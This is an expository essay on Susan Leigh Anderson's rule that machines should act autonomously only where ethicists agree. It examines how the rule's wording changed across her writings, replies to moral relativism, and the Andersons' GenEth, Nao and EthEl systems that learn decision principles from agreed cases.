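# Susan Leigh Anderson's view that machines should act only where ethicists agree

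## What Anderson's rule says

The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson holds that we should let machines function autonomously "only in areas where there is agreement among ethicists" about which behavior is acceptable. The quotation comes from her plainest statement of the rule, a 2016 article under her own name titled *If Hollywood has taught us anything, it's that robots need ethics*. The article also circulates as *The Promise of Ethical Machines*, and Project Syndicate's *Susan Leigh Anderson* page lists it under that title with the date 16 December 2016.

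This consensus requirement is a rule for the people who build, buy or regulate a machine to follow when deciding whether to withhold autonomy from it. Anderson treats agreement among ethicists as necessary for a robot to act autonomously, but she does not say it is enough. In the same article, she wants the robot to be given ethical principles before it starts work, so that it can handle situations nobody anticipated and justify what it did.

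### Machine ethics and its vocabulary

Anderson earned her doctorate in philosophy at the University of California, Los Angeles, and is professor emerita at the University of Connecticut, as Byford notes in *Machine Ethics with Susan and Michael Anderson* (2017). Her main collaborator is Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford and, according to UConn Today's *The Ethical Robot* (2010), her husband. They started work on machine ethics around 2000, co-chaired a symposium on it in 2005 and edited a Cambridge University Press volume on it in 2011. They wrote most statements of the consensus requirement together, but she alone wrote the 2016 article and "Machine Metaethics", a chapter in the 2011 volume.

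Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines themselves behave ethically. In the ethics of using machines, by contrast, the user is responsible for behaving well. In the 2011 volume *Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson illustrate the difference with vacuum cleaners. A person steers an ordinary one around the room, while a Roomba moves around on its own. They call a machine "autonomous" if, once people have designed it, it does a substantial part of what it does without human intervention, whether or not it has free will.

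The philosopher James Moor distinguished implicit from explicit ethical agents. A cash machine is an implicit ethical agent if its programmers made sure it cheats neither the bank nor the customer, because they did the ethical thinking and the machine does none. An explicit ethical agent represents the situation, the available actions and an ethical theory, and calculates the best action much as a chess program calculates the best move. Susan Anderson thinks the ultimate goal of machine ethics is to build explicit agents. In her view, people will accept a machine as ethical only if it can justify its behavior by citing a principle they find plausible. Ethicists are needed to supply the ethics such a machine calculates with.

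The Andersons ask ethicists for help with conflicts between duties. They follow W. D. Ross, who held in 1930 that people have several prima facie duties, each of which binds unless a stronger duty overrides it in the situation. Their 2009 article *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* gives an example. You have promised to clean your elderly parents' gutters today. As you leave, a friend to whom you owe a favor calls because her car has broken down and she needs a ride. The duties to keep a promise, help people and repay a favor now conflict, and Ross offered only intuition for choosing between them. The Andersons want a decision principle instead, and they derive it from cases on which ethicists already agree. Agreement therefore matters to them even before the question of what a machine may do, because they can't learn the principle without agreed cases.

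### One decision or a whole domain

The rule's wording has changed over the years, enough to change what it permits. In *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, Anderson and Anderson (2015) reject the relativist view that right and wrong hold only relative to a society or an individual, but they say machines "should not be making decisions" where ethicists have no consensus "at present" about what is ethically correct. This restriction applies to decisions and ends if ethicists come to agree. Anderson's 2016 article refers to "areas" instead of decisions. The broadest version appears in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), a joint reply to two critics of the field, van Wynsberghe and Robbins, in which each contributor signed separate passages. There the Andersons argue that we should not let machines function autonomously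 in any domain where they might face questions on which ethicists have reached no consensus.

An eldercare robot could remind residents to take their medicine, fetch things for them and call a nurse when someone is in distress. Suppose ethicists agree about everything it does, with one exception. About once a year, a resident with early dementia skips a pill and begs the robot not to tell her daughter, and ethicists disagree about whether it should keep quiet.

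The 2015 wording allows the robot to work all year if it leaves that one decision to somebody else. The 2019 wording bars it from eldercare entirely, because it might face the disputed case, even if only once a year. The 2016 wording gives no clear answer, because the result depends on how large an "area" is. If the area is all of eldercare, someone has to decide whether one disputed case a year means that ethicists don't agree about it. If an area can be as small as telling relatives about missed pills, the robot loses only that task.

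Taken literally, the 2019 version could rule out the eldercare robot that the Andersons themselves have been developing. They describe the robot in the same passage to show that ethical dilemmas need not be matters of life and death. It continually weighs the patient's autonomy, the doctor's instructions, the avoidance of harm, signs that the patient is incapacitated, and its own need to stay charged. At some point, a resident would very likely present such a robot with a case that divides ethicists, and one such case is enough to trigger the ban.

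The Andersons may not have meant anything so severe. The strict sentence comes in the middle of a defense of the field, right after they complain that critics reject all of machine ethics because of a few extreme dilemmas, and giving up the contested domains is a natural concession at that point. Earlier in the same reply, they say only that there may be "cases" in which they do not want machines to decide. They also use the word "domain" loosely. In the 2015 paper it covers entire lines of work, such as eldercare or search and rescue, but in GenEth, the program they built to learn decision principles from ethicists' judgments, a domain can be a single dilemma with two possible actions. If the 2019 ban applies to domains of that size, a robot could stay in its workplace but not decide that one question, which is close to the effect of the 2015 wording.

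The case-by-case version also has a practical difficulty: a robot can hand over a disputed decision only if it can tell at the time that the decision is disputed. In a published discussion, Anderson, Anderson and colleagues' *Towards Moral Machines* (2021), Susan Anderson explained that, on her view, a machine never has to work out whether a situation is ethically significant, because the learned principle covers all its actions, however trivial. This spares the robot one kind of mistake. But a principle that ranks every set of options will also rank them in disputed cases, and the ranking may not show that ethicists would disagree about it. Unless someone identifies the disputed cases beforehand, the broad ban is the safer rule, despite its drawbacks.

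The wording had also varied before 2019. The Andersons wrote of "actions" and "activities" in 2009, and of "situations" in a 2010 article for Scientific American. The introduction to their 2011 volume has "areas", and Susan Anderson's own chapter in it has "domains". The tone also became firmer. The 2009 article says that we should "probably" not let machines act without a consensus, and the 2011 introduction calls it "unwise" to develop autonomous machines where ethicists disagree. By 2015 the "probably" was gone. Throughout, it remained unclear how much a single disagreement rules out.

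*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey of the field, reports the position as a rule about cases, under which a machine should not act autonomously where there is no consensus on the most ethical way to act. The survey then objects that this gives up every benefit the machines could bring, such as the large number of accidents that driverless cars could prevent. It adds that banning certain machines does nothing to encourage the conversation that might produce a consensus. These are good objections to a ban on whole domains, but they have much less force against a rule that removes single decisions, at least where the machine can pass a decision on in time. The Andersons had already accepted in their 2009 article that limiting machines in this way may mean "we cannot use them as some would like", although Susan Anderson later changed her mind about driverless cars.

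### Correct or merely acceptable

The wordings also differ in what ethicists have to agree on. The 2010 wording requires agreement on what is ethically "permissible", the 2015 and 2019 wordings on what is ethically "correct", and the 2016 wording on "acceptable behavior".

Suppose a resident puts off his pills for the second time. Some ethicists think the robot should call a nurse at once, and others think it should try again in ten minutes, but all of them regard either course as acceptable. They agree about acceptable behavior but disagree about the correct act, so the 2016 rule lets the robot proceed and the 2015 rule does not. Although both acts are acceptable, they are not tied, because each group thinks the other has chosen the worse option. The 2015 paper's allowance for ties, which lets its robot pick freely among actions that its principle ranks equally, therefore does not apply.

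Agreement on what is acceptable is easier to reach, so the 2016 wording would admit more machines. But it fits poorly with what the Andersons want machines to do. They present their eldercare robot's use of a principle to select the best action in each situation as a significant feature, where a more cautious design would only check whether an action is acceptable. In the 2019 reply they insist that ethics means doing the best action even when that involves some harm. Their example is a robot minding a small child, which might rightly push him over to keep him out of the path of a speeding car. The 2016 article also criticizes work on machine behavior for dwelling too much on "refraining". For a robot to do the best thing available, ethicists must agree on what is best, as the 2015 wording requires, and not only on the bounds it should stay within. Susan Anderson's 2011 chapter also refers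 to "correct" behavior, so the 2016 phrase seems to be the looser language of a newspaper column and not a considered retreat.

### Why ethicists, and why agreement

Anderson favors relying on ethicists because she thinks they know more about ethics than laypeople do. She wrote in 2016 that ethics is a long-studied field that "goes far beyond laypersons' intuitions". In the 2021 discussion she specified that she meant applied ethicists who know the domain in question and "have an expertise that others lack". Michael Anderson suggested in the same discussion that people resist the idea because everyone makes ethical decisions daily, which makes it hard to see what an expert could add.

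The 2011 introduction gives a good example of what an expert might add, in its discussion of a demonstration video of a mobile robot that does little more than set and give reminders. The robot asks a woman whether she has taken her medication, has her show it the empty pillbox, and lectures her on the importance of taking it. A relative watches over the internet, and nothing suggests that the woman knows. The robot promises to tell her when her favorite show is on, though there is no sign that it could weigh a promise against a more important duty. When the show starts, she has guests and sends the robot away. It leaves, complaining that she no longer loves it, which delights the guests. The Andersons see needless paternalism toward an adult who is presumably competent, a probable invasion of privacy, a careless promise, and a false suggestion that the machine can love.

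The example supports the modest claim that people trained in ethics notice problems that designers miss. The consensus requirement depends on a stronger claim. The same introduction asks AI researchers to defer to ethicists both on when a machine's behavior raises ethical concerns and on which behavior is acceptable. Being good at spotting moral problems is limited evidence of being good at solving them, and philosophers dispute whether ethicists are good at solving them.

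Ethicists' expertise explains why Anderson consults them, but not why they must agree before a machine may act. She gives a prudential reason for that requirement in one sentence of the 2016 article, which says that otherwise we risk a backlash against letting any machine function autonomously. A robot that takes one side of a live moral dispute will outrage people on the other side, who may then oppose other machines too. Even machines that do nothing controversial, such as the one that fetches a resident's book, could lose permission to act autonomously. Keeping machines out of disputed areas therefore protects their use in undisputed ones. Anderson's prediction of a backlash is reasonable, though she gives no evidence for it in the article.

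But a backlash depends on what the public thinks. Ethicists might all agree on a policy that most people find monstrous, and there would still be a backlash. They might also argue for decades over a point nobody else cares about, and a machine could then act on either view without provoking one. Taken alone, the backlash argument is a reason to ask the public. Anderson partly moved toward this position in 2021, when she accepted that public opinion has a place in decisions about emerging technologies.

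In their 2019 reply, the Andersons still connect ethicists' agreement with public acceptance, under the heading of trust. They want people to be able to inspect a machine's principle and the clear cases it was derived from, which were settled by a consensus of applied ethicists. Someone who objects to what a robot did can then look up the reasons. If the robot acted on a disputed judgment, its makers could point only to the opinion of whichever ethicist they consulted.

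### Where agreement is missing

Where ethicists disagree, the Andersons recommend keeping humans in the loop, with a person making the decision and the machine at most assisting. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins had described one such system, Corti, which evaluates emergency calls. It estimates the risk that a caller is having a heart attack, and the person taking the call decides what to do.

If ethicists cannot agree on whether the robot should tell the daughter about the missed pill, they cannot tell the nurse what to do either, and she may well choose badly. But she can answer for her own decision. The Andersons hold that machines lack the qualities that would make them morally responsible, and that the people who designed and built a machine should be blamed for its unethical behavior. The Andersons do not offer this difference as a reason for the rule, but it may be the best reason for preferring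 a fallible person to a fallible machine when nobody knows which act is right.

Handing a decision over also takes time and requires someone to receive it. In the reply by Poulsen and colleagues, Ben Byford notes that in many domains, especially driving, events move too fast for people to react. Fabio Fossa observes in the same reply that a machine built to freeze whenever a situation calls for moral evaluation would not really be autonomous and would lose much of its appeal. Neither directs his point at the Andersons, and eldercare usually leaves more time than driving does. But the Andersons justify their eldercare robot partly by the shortage of human carers, and they picture it helping a person who wants to stay at home when no trained human is available. If the robot stops to ask for a human decision, there may be nobody there to make it.

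## How the rule answers moral relativism and disagreement

To build an explicit ethical agent, somebody has to decide which moral judgments are correct. If right and wrong vary between societies or between people, there seem to be no correct judgments to build in. The judgments ethicists agree on would then be one small group's opinion.

A relativist could still program a robot to follow the local moral code. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004), relativists usually hold that moral judgments can be true, but only relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of a group. Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki made a similar proposal for household robots in 2005. They worried that rules chosen by ethicists might not be universal, so they suggested that robots search the web for common opinions and behavior and imitate the majority. The Andersons think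 that relativism is false, and they also suspected that people would demand better than average conduct from a machine.

### The Andersons' argument

The Andersons set out their reply to relativism in 2007 and repeated the core of it in their 2009 article. They first argue that if whatever the majority in a society approves is right there, nobody can criticize that society for it, however heinous it is. Likewise, if each person's beliefs settle what is right for that person, nobody can criticize someone for acting on them. Yet ethicists and most other people think that torturing a baby or keeping slaves is wrong, even where people approve of it.

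They then turn to tolerance, which makes relativism attractive to many people. A relativist cannot call anything absolutely good, and that includes tolerance.

The Andersons argue that differing customs and moral disagreement don't make all views equally correct. They grant relativists that societies have different customs, and that experts in ethics cannot yet agree on some hard questions, such as abortion. But we can respect customs where nothing ethical is at stake, and an unsettled question may still have a right answer. Ethicists can look for it by checking whether one position follows from principles they all accept, or fits better with their other beliefs.

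The line between custom and ethics is hard to draw. In the 2021 discussion by Anderson and colleagues, Susan Anderson said that ethically relevant features are present whenever an autonomous machine interacts with people, which seems to leave nothing to custom alone. Perhaps custom only affects how a robot carries out a duty. For example, it should treat every resident with respect, but whether using her first name is respectful depends on where she lives. This account fits forms of address better than it fits the resident who begs the robot not to tell her daughter about a missed pill, since families may disagree about whether the daughter's claim to know is a custom or a moral right.

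Because some ethical questions are unsettled, the Andersons conclude that a machine's ethics can be no more complete than accepted ethical theory and must allow updates as ethicists resolve their disputes. They care more about consistency than completeness, and they expect programming a theory to expose contradictions in it. In 2007 they hoped machines would not often have to act in disputed areas, but by 2009 they wanted to keep machines out of those areas. The consensus requirement lets them admit that ethics is unfinished and still support the use of some machines.

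### What relativists can say back

The argument from atrocities works best against relativists who judge each society by its own standards. But under a more common form of relativism, people judge an act by their own standards wherever it takes place, so a relativist who rejects slavery can condemn it anywhere.

Gilbert Harman, one of the best-known defenders of relativism, compares moral judgments to judgments about motion. In *Relativism Truth and Testing*, he imagines that Jill, on Saturn, looks at him and says he is moving. He is moving relative to her framework, but he still judges that he is at rest because he uses the framework salient to him. In the same way, he could judge a distant society by his own moral framework.

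One part of Harman's theory is more vulnerable to the Andersons' charge. He argues that saying a person ought to do something implies that she has a motivating reason to do it, and that people are likely to have such reasons only if they have implicitly agreed with others on what to do. On this view, we could not say that a slaveholder outside our agreement ought to have freed his slaves, whatever else we said about him.

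The Andersons could also reply that relative condemnation is too weak. The slaveholder's approval is as true in his framework as our condemnation is in ours, so it is unclear whether we still disagree with him. Someone who says an act is legal in her country doesn't disagree with someone who says it is illegal in his. Boghossian, in *Three Kinds of Relativism*, thinks that the famous cases from physics are a poor model for relativism. One difference may be that "moving relative to Saturn" gives an astronomer all the information she needs, while "wrong relative to our code" may only describe what our code contains, and a slaveholder could accept that description and still keep his slaves.

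If relativism prevents us from condemning atrocities in the way the Andersons want, that is uncomfortable, but it does not prove relativism false. To insist that slavery is absolutely wrong is to assume what relativists deny. The best reply is that we may have more reason to believe the Holocaust was objectively wrong than to accept any argument for relativism. This reply is respectable, but its strength depends on how good those arguments are, and the Andersons' short discussions do not examine them.

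David Wong's version of relativism avoids much of the difficulty. Wong holds that more than one morality can be true, but human nature limits which ones can be. A morality has to promote social cooperation and allow individuals to flourish, so a society cannot make a practice right just by approving of it. Within these limits, societies can rank shared values, such as individual rights and social utility, differently without any of them being mistaken. To refute Wong, the Andersons would have to show that one ranking is the only correct one. Objectivists can also ask Wong which ranking applies to a dissenter, or to someone who belongs to two groups with conflicting values.

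The Andersons' point about tolerance is sound and removes a popular reason for liking relativism, but it does not refute relativism. Wong (1998), in *Moral relativism*, separates the doctrine that there is no single true morality from the doctrine that we must not judge or interfere with people whose morality differs from ours. A relativist can hold the first without the second.

### Does agreement show who is right?

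In their 2015 paper, Anderson and Anderson answer relativists by saying that in many particular dilemmas ethicists agree about which features matter and what to do. Relativists can accept this, because they expect people who share a moral framework to settle many of their disputes. Ethicists may share one because they come from similar cultures and have similar training. In that case, their agreement is evidence of their background, not of what is right.

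This could matter in eldercare. Wong distinguishes moralities that center on family and community from those that center on individual rights. If the resident who skipped her pill is fully competent, ethicists from a rights-centered tradition might all agree that the robot should keep her secret, while ethicists from a family-centered tradition might all agree that it should tell her daughter. The two groups could disagree in this way without either making a mistake about facts or logic.

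The Andersons could reply that shared training doesn't discredit agreement among ethicists. Doctors share training too, and we don't dismiss their agreement about antibiotics as a habit of the profession. Training may make ethicists better informed and more careful, so that they agree because they have understood the case. But doctors can also check whether their patients recover, and ethicists have no comparable test. A better reply is that training does not reliably produce agreement. Ethicists with similar educations still disagree about abortion, so their education is unlikely to be the whole explanation when they do agree.

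Some moral agreement also crosses cultures, so shared training is less likely to explain it. Versions of the Golden Rule appear in the Analects of Confucius and in Buddhist texts, and many otherwise different societies prohibit lying, stealing and killing. Such agreement is better evidence for the Andersons' view than agreement among colleagues. But it mostly concerns general rules, and a robot needs guidance when those rules conflict. Two societies may both value honesty and health and still rank them differently, as Wong's theory allows.

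### A rule that relativists could accept

These doubts are serious if ethicists' agreement is meant as evidence of moral truth. But agreement can also serve as a practical condition for deploying a machine, and then their reasons for agreeing matter much less.

Anderson and Anderson come close to separating these two roles in 2009, when they consider what would follow if ethicists did not agree about any cases. From the ethicist's perspective, they repeat their argument against relativism and add that a framework listing a dilemma's features and their intensities may resolve the dispute, or at least show exactly what ethicists disagree about. Their third response, given "from the AI perspective", is the restriction on machines, which does not depend on the other two.

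A relativist could accept Susan Anderson's view that machines should act only where ethicists agree. Her later reason for it was the risk of a public backlash, which would do the same damage if there were no absolute truths about how robots should behave. Adam Poulsen, a co-author of the 2019 reply, defends a similar limit without claiming to know such truths. He wants machines to make ethical decisions only within predetermined situations "in the absence of absolute moral truths". He writes as if people might still discover these truths, so he is not arguing for relativism, but his limit would make just as much sense if there were none.

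The consensus requirement therefore doesn't depend on the argument against relativism, but some of the Andersons' other claims do. In her 2016 article, Anderson predicts that machines will behave more ethically than most people and serve as role models. A relativist could say only that the machines would follow a particular code more faithfully. Relativism also makes it harder to say that updating a machine's principles improves them. The Andersons cite slavery as a question on which consensus emerged over time. If a slaveholding society had built robots that followed the consensus of its own moral authorities, and later reprogrammed them to treat everyone as free, the Andersons would call the change a correction. A relativist could also call it progress if the society had come to see what its existing values implied, but that explanation may not fit every moral change we want to call progress.

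A manufacturer that sells robots abroad can ship the same robot to every country if ethicists' agreement reveals what is right everywhere, but if agreement is only a condition for local use, it has to find out whether ethicists in each country agree. When interviewers asked Susan Anderson about cultural differences in 2021, she defended the expertise of applied ethicists. For driverless cars, however, she suggested adopting the majority's view, "probably for a particular society". She suggested this because she wanted the public to accept the cars, so she wasn't conceding relativism, but her suggestion does allow the rules for a machine to differ between countries.

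### How machines should treat us

Whichever role agreement plays, the rule permits few useful machines unless ethicists agree fairly often. The Andersons expect them to. In the 2015 paper they claim that people will agree more readily about how a machine should treat them than about how people should treat each other. They give no evidence for this claim in that paper, but their other writings suggest that people disagree about what they owe each other because they evolved to favor themselves and their own group, which distorts their views. Susan Anderson argued in 2016 that we would not want to build this bias into machines, and that we can therefore be more objective about their behavior than about our own.

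In the 2019 reply, the Andersons compare this perspective with a thought experiment by the political philosopher John Rawls. Rawls asked which principles of justice people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they would be in society. Since any of them might turn out to be the neediest, they would have reason to protect the needy. The Andersons think asking how machines should treat us has a similar effect, because we stop asking how to keep or improve our own positions.

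The comparison with Rawls's veil of ignorance is only partly right. A person thinking about a robot's duties has no reason to make them easy, because she does not have to carry them out. But she still knows how the robot's decisions will affect her, which she would not know behind the veil. The resident knows that the secret is hers, and the daughter knows that she is the one the robot would tell. When families argue about where a rescue robot should search first after an earthquake, they know which part of the city their relatives are in.

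*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger and McKee, 2023) reports five studies with 2,508 participants. The participants chose principles for an AI assistant, so they were already thinking about how a machine should treat people. The researchers still had to place them behind a veil as a separate step, which would have been unnecessary if thinking about machines were enough to make people ignore their own positions.

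The Andersons' claim also assumes that self-interest causes much of our moral disagreement. Objectivists often say this, but it is hard to establish empirically. Two ethicists who will never live with a care robot can still disagree about the resident's secret because one gives more weight to her autonomy and the other to her health. They would disagree in the same way about a human nurse. The Andersons can't easily reply that robots are a special case, because they deny that machines should follow a different morality from people. The 2021 interviewers also mentioned an MIT experiment in which people from different cultures responded differently to dilemmas involving driverless cars. Those people were not ethicists, but they disagreed even when considering how machines should treat us.

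A weaker version of the claim is more plausible. A robot has no children to favor and no savings to protect, so nobody has to decide how much it should sacrifice for a patient. Moral philosophers disagree a great deal about how much people must sacrifice for others, but most of that dispute doesn't apply to robots. A robot still faces conflicts between the people it serves, and between one person's freedom and her health.

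## How agreement shapes and limits her machines

The Andersons' machines learn from agreement among ethicists, which is also a condition for letting them act. The project's website, Machine Ethics, lists four steps. The developers first establish cases on which there is general agreement. They then identify the features and duties in those cases, derive a principle that balances the duties when they conflict, and put the principle into a working system.

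### From agreed cases to a principle

GenEth handles the middle two steps. Anderson and Anderson explain in *GenEth* (2014) that the program starts with no list of what matters ethically. An ethicist describes to it a dilemma with two possible actions, then enters particular cases, naming the relevant features, how strongly each is present, and which action is better. The program infers a duty to maximize any feature that counts in favor of an action, such as respect for autonomy, and a duty to minimize any feature that counts against one, such as harm. It then represents each action as a list of scores, one for each duty, which are positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it.

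The Andersons' main example is a car that can take over from its driver. In the second of six cases in their 2015 paper, a driver keeps drifting in and out of his lane, with nothing visible on the road ahead. The agreed verdict is that the car should take control.

| Duty | Take control | Leave the driver in control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent collisions | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Stay in lane | 1 | −1 | 2 |
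| Respect the driver's autonomy | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Keep within the speed limit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prevent imminent harm to people | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The program subtracts the worse action's scores from the better action's, so (1, 1, −1, 0, 0) minus (1, −1, 1, 0, 0) gives (0, 2, −2, 0, 0). Taking control gains two points on lane-keeping and loses two on autonomy, and the verdict means the gain matters more here. The program also stores the reversed case, (0, −2, 2, 0, 0), as an example of a preference the principle must exclude.

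GenEth then looks for a principle using inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that infers logical rules from positive and negative examples. A principle is a set of alternative clauses, each setting a minimum difference for each duty. One action is preferable to another if it meets all the minimums in at least one clause. The search begins with minimums so low that every action counts as preferable to every other. The program raises them until no reversed case qualifies, and adds another clause if this excludes an agreed case. It stops when the principle covers every agreed case and no reversed one.

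In the first driving case, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object, and the car should leave him alone. From this case, GenEth learns only that an action must not score two points lower than the alternative on autonomy. That principle would give the wrong answer in the second case, where the driver is drifting, so GenEth revises it. An action now qualifies if it scores at least one point higher than the alternative on lane-keeping, or if it scores no more than one point lower on each of lane-keeping and autonomy. Taking control from the drifting driver meets the first condition.

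Together, the six cases produce five clauses. Roughly, the car should take over to keep the driver in his lane, prevent a collision or protect someone from harm. It should also stop him from speeding, unless he may be trying to save a life, for example by rushing a passenger to the hospital.

Six cases leave large gaps. Suppose a child runs into the road, the driver swerves into an empty lane, and taking control would mean holding the car in its original lane. Taking control then satisfies the clause about lane-keeping, and leaving the driver alone satisfies the clause about preventing harm. Each action counts as preferable to the other, so the two are tied and the machine may take either, even though no ethicist agreed that it may hit the child.

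The Andersons acknowledge that the principle is incomplete and expect more cases to refine it. A single case like this one would probably close the gap. But they look for the most general principle that fits the agreed cases, so that it also gives provisional answers in cases nobody has judged. The ethicists have agreed on the examples, and the rest of the car's behavior is extrapolated from them. A machine could therefore meet the consensus requirement in training and still act in ways that ethicists would reject or dispute.

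### When ethicists judge a case differently

Suppose that two ethicists disagree about the drifting driver. The Andersons do not report such a disagreement, but it illustrates how their method works. The first ethicist wants the car to take control, which gives (0, 2, −2, 0, 0) as a case the principle must cover. The second wants it to leave the driver alone, which gives the reverse, (0, −2, 2, 0, 0). The first verdict requires the principle to exclude this reversed case, so no consistent principle can fit both verdicts.

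The Andersons respond to a contradiction by looking for a difference between the cases. Perhaps the first ethicist imagined a driver falling asleep and the second imagined one steering around potholes. Adding the driver's alertness as a feature splits the case in two, and the ethicists may agree about both. Or perhaps they imagined different amounts of drifting, which a scale with more degrees would separate. GenEth widened its scale in this way for the fourth driving case, in which a driver starts braking for a bale of hay although the vehicle close behind will run into him.

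But the ethicists may have imagined the same alert driver drifting by the same amount and differ only about how much his autonomy matters, in which case adding a feature won't settle the dispute. The 2014 paper recommends using GenEth to find out whether a dispute concerns the features, their degrees or their relative weights. If ethicists still disagree about the weights, the consensus requirement bars the car from making that decision.

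The same paper suggests that a clause might carry a degree of certainty, perhaps based on how large a majority of ethicists agreed on its training cases. This would partly solve the problem of a robot that cannot tell when a decision is disputed, because it could ask a person whenever the certainty was low. It would also mean training the machine on cases where ethicists only mostly agree, which is a looser standard than consensus.

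### Why the work began in medicine

The Andersons first tested their approach in medical ethics because they thought agreement was easiest to find there. In the 2021 discussion by Anderson and colleagues, Susan Anderson said that medical ethics is well established and that people in the field agree on using Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's principles to frame discussions. In 2007, the Andersons had also argued that medicine's goal, the patient's health, is easy to defend, whereas in business or law the goal may be profit or a guilty client's acquittal, and ethics only limits how people pursue it.

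The Andersons chose a dilemma that health care workers often face. A competent adult refuses a recommended treatment, and the worker must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. Three duties may conflict: respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm (nonmaleficence) and doing good (beneficence). They scored each from −2, for a serious violation, to +2. The program learned from a few cases that the worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either violate nonmaleficence to any degree or severely violate beneficence. Susan Anderson thinks this supports Ross's view that harming someone is worse than failing to help.

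With these scores, only 18 cases of the dilemma were possible. The Andersons taught the program four of them and reported that it answered the other 14 correctly. They took the correct answers from a 1989 discussion of similar cases by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and assumed that bioethicists generally agreed with them. That assumption was reasonable for a first demonstration, but nobody had measured the consensus behind their first principle.

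The Andersons started with this dilemma but later thought it unlikely that anyone would give it to an autonomous machine, because it is so ethically sensitive. It was also the most contested of the four kinds of dilemma in their Ethical Turing Test. Before the learned principle can be applied, someone also has to judge whether the patient's refusal is fully autonomous, which depends on whether she understands her situation and whether pain, irrational fear or family pressure is influencing her. That judgment may be the hardest part of the decision. Their first program to use the principle, MedEthEx, only advised a human user, who could ignore its advice.

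### The eldercare robot

The Andersons did let a machine remind patients to take medicine, a task that involves the same three duties. *Robot Be Good* (Anderson and Anderson, 2010) describes programming a learned principle into Nao, a small humanoid robot that can walk to a patient, bring the medicine and e-mail an overseer. The overseer, usually a doctor, enters when the dose is due, how much harm the patient could suffer and how much benefit the patient could lose by missing it, and how soon each could happen. The robot uses this information to calculate how its duty scores change over time. It reminds the patient when doing so becomes preferable to waiting, and notifies the overseer only when the patient could suffer harm or lose considerable benefit.

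Nao's principle is simpler than the one for treatment refusal. The robot should challenge a patient's decision whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote her welfare. The Andersons assume that the patient is a competent adult, so the robot never has to assess her competence. But this also makes the principle more intrusive in one respect, since a health care worker would challenge a refusal only if it was not fully autonomous. The robot's principle is easier to accept because the challenges are mild. The robot can nag the patient or tell the doctor. Even so, some ethicists may think a competent adult is entitled to skip a pill without a machine reporting her.

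The Andersons also imagine a more capable robot, EthEl, that uses one principle for everything it does in an assisted-living facility. In their 2015 paper, EthEl reminds a resident to take a medicine that will make him more comfortable. He is in the middle of a conversation and says he will take it later. Little is at stake yet, so his autonomy has priority and EthEl continues its rounds, stopping to fetch a book for someone else. By the second reminder, he will soon be in considerable pain without the medicine, so when he ignores the robot, it informs a nurse.

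The 2010 article describes a different kind of conflict, in which two residents want the television remote for different programs. The robot gives it to the one who did not get her choice the day before, and explains why. Ethicists could probably agree on that decision easily. The Andersons have this kind of agreement in mind when they expect the rule to leave machines plenty to do.

### Which work the rule admits

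The Andersons expect agreement in assisted driving, search and rescue, medication reminders and much other eldercare. Machines usually have specific, limited jobs, and they argue that it is easier to settle how a machine should behave in one job than to find ethical rules for all of human life. Principles can also differ between jobs. In her 2016 article, Anderson wants a rescue robot to consider how many victims an area may contain and how likely they are to survive. An eldercare robot caring for one person can ignore such questions but has to respect that person's autonomy.

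For many years the Andersons excluded domains that require life-and-death decisions. Susan Anderson explained in 2021 that these decisions are controversial because ordinary people often make them emotionally and even ethicists disagree about how to weigh the relevant factors. The exclusion therefore follows from the consensus requirement, not from a separate rule about danger. In one of the assisted-driving cases, the car takes over because the driver is about to hit a pedestrian and has not begun to brake. A life is at stake, but the decision is uncontroversial because nobody thinks the car should let the pedestrian die.

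Search and rescue is harder to reconcile with the exclusion. A robot that decides where to dig first may be deciding who lives. Ethicists would presumably agree that, all else being equal, it should go to a building where it can save five people before a building where it can save one. But if survival is always less likely in a poor district because the buildings there collapse completely, a robot that maximizes the number of lives saved might never search that district first, and ethicists could well disagree about whether that is fair. If they do, the rule allows robots to do only part of the work, and a person would have to set the priorities in the disputed cases.

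### The change of mind about driverless cars

Driverless cars were in the excluded group, because a crash may force a choice between lives. In the 2021 discussion, Susan Anderson said that she now saw them as "very different". She argued that causing the least harm must be a central concern of any action or policy, and that everyone agrees on this. Human drivers are often distracted, tired or impaired, so a world with only driverless cars would have fewer deaths. The remaining obstacle was public resistance, which she attributed largely to a death that a driverless car had caused in Arizona. She therefore suggested letting a majority of the public decide what the cars should do when a crash could be fatal.

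Her prediction about harm has some support. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in the United States, has published its own comparisons, in which its cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. These comparisons cover only Waymo's cars on the roads they use, so they do not show what would happen if no humans drove. Nor is it possible to tell from injury crashes alone how many deaths the cars would prevent.

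The ethical premise is less secure, because ethicists who agree that less harm is better, other things being equal, may still disagree about who should bear the harm that remains. If driverless cars halved total deaths but killed more cyclists, some ethicists would object on the cyclists' behalf. Anderson's own theory allows this objection, because on Ross's view no duty is absolute, not even the duty to prevent harm.

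She says she came to accept a role for the public through discussions with Edmond Awad, who led a large online survey about whom driverless cars should spare. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) argue that even if ethicists agreed on how the cars should resolve moral dilemmas, their work would be useless if citizens disagreed with them. Awad later worked with both Andersons and Beishui Liao on a method that gives experts and the public separate tasks.

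In *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion* (Awad, Anderson and colleagues, 2020), experts first choose which features of a case may count. The researchers turn these features into short scenarios, members of the public choose between the outcomes, and the majority's choice becomes the verdict on each case. As in GenEth, inductive logic programming then extracts a principle, which the researchers can express both as a rule for machines and as a policy that people can read. The main difference from GenEth is that the public's answers replace the ethicists' verdicts.

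The demonstration used 16 dilemmas from Awad's survey, with about 15,500 responses from some 1,200 people. In each dilemma the car either continues or swerves, and the people it might hit differ in number, sex and whether they are crossing legally. The majority spared the legal crossers every time. The respondents were mostly male, college-educated and in their twenties or thirties, so Awad and colleagues recommend a nationally representative sample for real use.

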